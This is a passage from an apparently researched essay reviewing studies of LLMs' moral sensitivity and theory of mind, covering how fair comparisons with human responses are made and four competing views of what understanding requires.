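Four of the six models were significantly better than people at picking out the relevant features of the published scenarios. On the new scenarios, none were significantly better and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's $\beta$ fell from 0.14 to −0.35, where 0 is the value for people's responses. This means judges preferred its list to a person's about 53% of the time for the published scenarios and 41% for the new ones.

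In these terms the reversal is moderate, though Kilov and colleagues call it striking. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers entered only the best of several people's responses to each scenario but used each model's first response. Different people wrote the responses in the two experiments, so better human answers in the second could explain part of the models' fall. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else, either because the judges couldn't recognise expert reasoning or because scenarios of this kind left little room for it.

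A larger study of newer models had more favourable results. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios. Then they added noise, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and asked again. They turned each feature into a vector and compared the two lists using cosine similarity. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. They conclude that the noise changed how many features the models listed but not the moral content.

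That measure would hardly notice a few mistakes, though. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean scenario, repeats all ten in the noisy one with a similarity of 0.85, and adds two irrelevant ones from the noise with a similarity of 0.61. The average for the twelve is

$$\frac{10\times 0.85+2\times 0.61}{12}=0.81$$

which is still within the range they found. The researchers also chose scenarios with plenty of moral vocabulary, so that each was a clear example of its type. A program that picked out words such as "betrayed" would find many of the same words after the noise went in. The 2025 study removed this sort of vocabulary, which makes it the better test of whether models see what matters without verbal cues. Repeating it with the newer models would be more informative than either study is alone.

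### When people fail too

People also fail some of these tests. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. If failing a story about a transparent box shows that GPT-3.5 has no theory of mind, it should show the same about people who fail it.

The stories may cause some of the errors. In Ullman's version with transparent containers, the text still says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a hurried reader could take to mean that John doesn't know where the cat is. People also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to ability. Many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads but right with a pencil. We can tell such a mistake from an inability by giving the person or the model more time, or a chance to check, and seeing whether the error goes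 away. In the curtains example, rewording the question was enough to remove the error.

A fair comparison therefore needs human answers to both the original and altered items. It also needs to select items and answers the same way for people and models. Choosing stories because models fail them makes models look bad, just as choosing illusions because they fool people does for people. Choosing the best of several human responses also puts models at a disadvantage. One remedy is to look for items that people get wrong and items that models get wrong, then give all of them to both groups.

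People and models should also be doing the same task. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined a test in which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good answer to a moral dilemma should cover. When models wrote ordinary answers, the three leading ones covered 68% to 72% of the points. When the models wrote checklists, as the philosophers had, they captured 84% to 89%.

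The smallest model compared, with 3 billion parameters, captured 81%, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have the moral knowledge. It could also mean that a long, generic checklist about harm, honesty and consent covers most of what anyone would say about any dilemma. Scoring each checklist against a different dilemma would show how much of the 81% is specific to each dilemma.

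Even on the same task, equal error rates would not show that people and models work in the same way, because they could get different items wrong, as with the toxicity ratings.

### Four views of what understanding takes

People disagree about these results partly because they have different ideas of what counts as understanding. One view is that predicting text involves no grasp of meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues, describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. In an earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus listens in on a cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't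 give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. The argument assumes that meaning connects words to something outside language, that models have access only to words, and that nobody could learn the connection from words alone. Schröder and colleagues' argument about similar wording and Loru and colleagues' warning about epistemia both partly resemble this argument.

The last assumption is the weakest. How much of the world a learner can recover from text is an empirical question, and the octopus fails only because its failure is built into the thought experiment. Models have since explained how to make many things they have never touched. Many also learn from images and human feedback, which the argument about words alone doesn't cover. Its defenders can reply that a model still only relates symbols to other symbols, however well it performs. But then the argument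 no longer predicts any particular mistake, and it can't be used to determine whether a model's rating depends on the insult or the swear word.

Kosinski takes nearly the opposite view, arguing in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025) that what people write depends on their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a model that predicts their words must model those processes too. Strimling and colleagues similarly take accurate predictions of everyday norms as a sign that language contains enough social knowledge to learn from. Strachan and colleagues are more cautious, and think GPT-4 may be able to make inferences about minds but doesn't do so spontaneously, as people do to reduce their uncertainty about each other.

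The weak point in Kosinski's argument is the word "must". Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a repeating cycle, without a theory of what caused them. Similarly, a model needs only textual patterns that correlate with the psychological process, and on familiar material a crude substitute for that process can do very well. LLaMA2-70B's perfect score on the faux pas test is a small example. The argument is stronger for unfamiliar material, where crude substitutes tend to fail, so new and altered test items are especially important.

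A third approach divides understanding into abilities that a model can have to varying degrees, and tests each one. Kilov and colleagues do this with their five steps of moral reasoning, and Strachan and colleagues treat theory of mind as a set of related abilities. The results fit this approach, since the same model often does well on one part and badly on another. The approach assumes that good enough tests can distinguish an ability from an imitation of it. That is doubtful if researchers look only at answers because, as Ullman points out, developers can train a model on any test once it is public. Looking inside the model, as Sahin and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem.

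The last view is that social judgement needs experience, or a stake in what happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people settle on the most likely reading of a situation because they have to decide whether to approach someone or keep away, while GPT-4 has no such need and can leave the question about Lisa open. They add that having no viewpoint of its own could make a false-belief test easier for a model, because people have to set aside what they know and a model may not have to.

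GPT-4's caution might come from its lack of a body, but Strachan and colleagues also give a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI trained the model to avoid claims it couldn't support. LLaMA2-70B has no body either, and its answers never expressed uncertainty, so lacking a body doesn't explain the caution on its own.

The broader claim rests on the premise that judging conduct requires caring about it. That may be true of being a moral person, and if competence is defined that way, models lack it. The premise is much less convincing for recognising how a remark affects someone, since bullies often know exactly which comment will hurt without having any concern for the victim.
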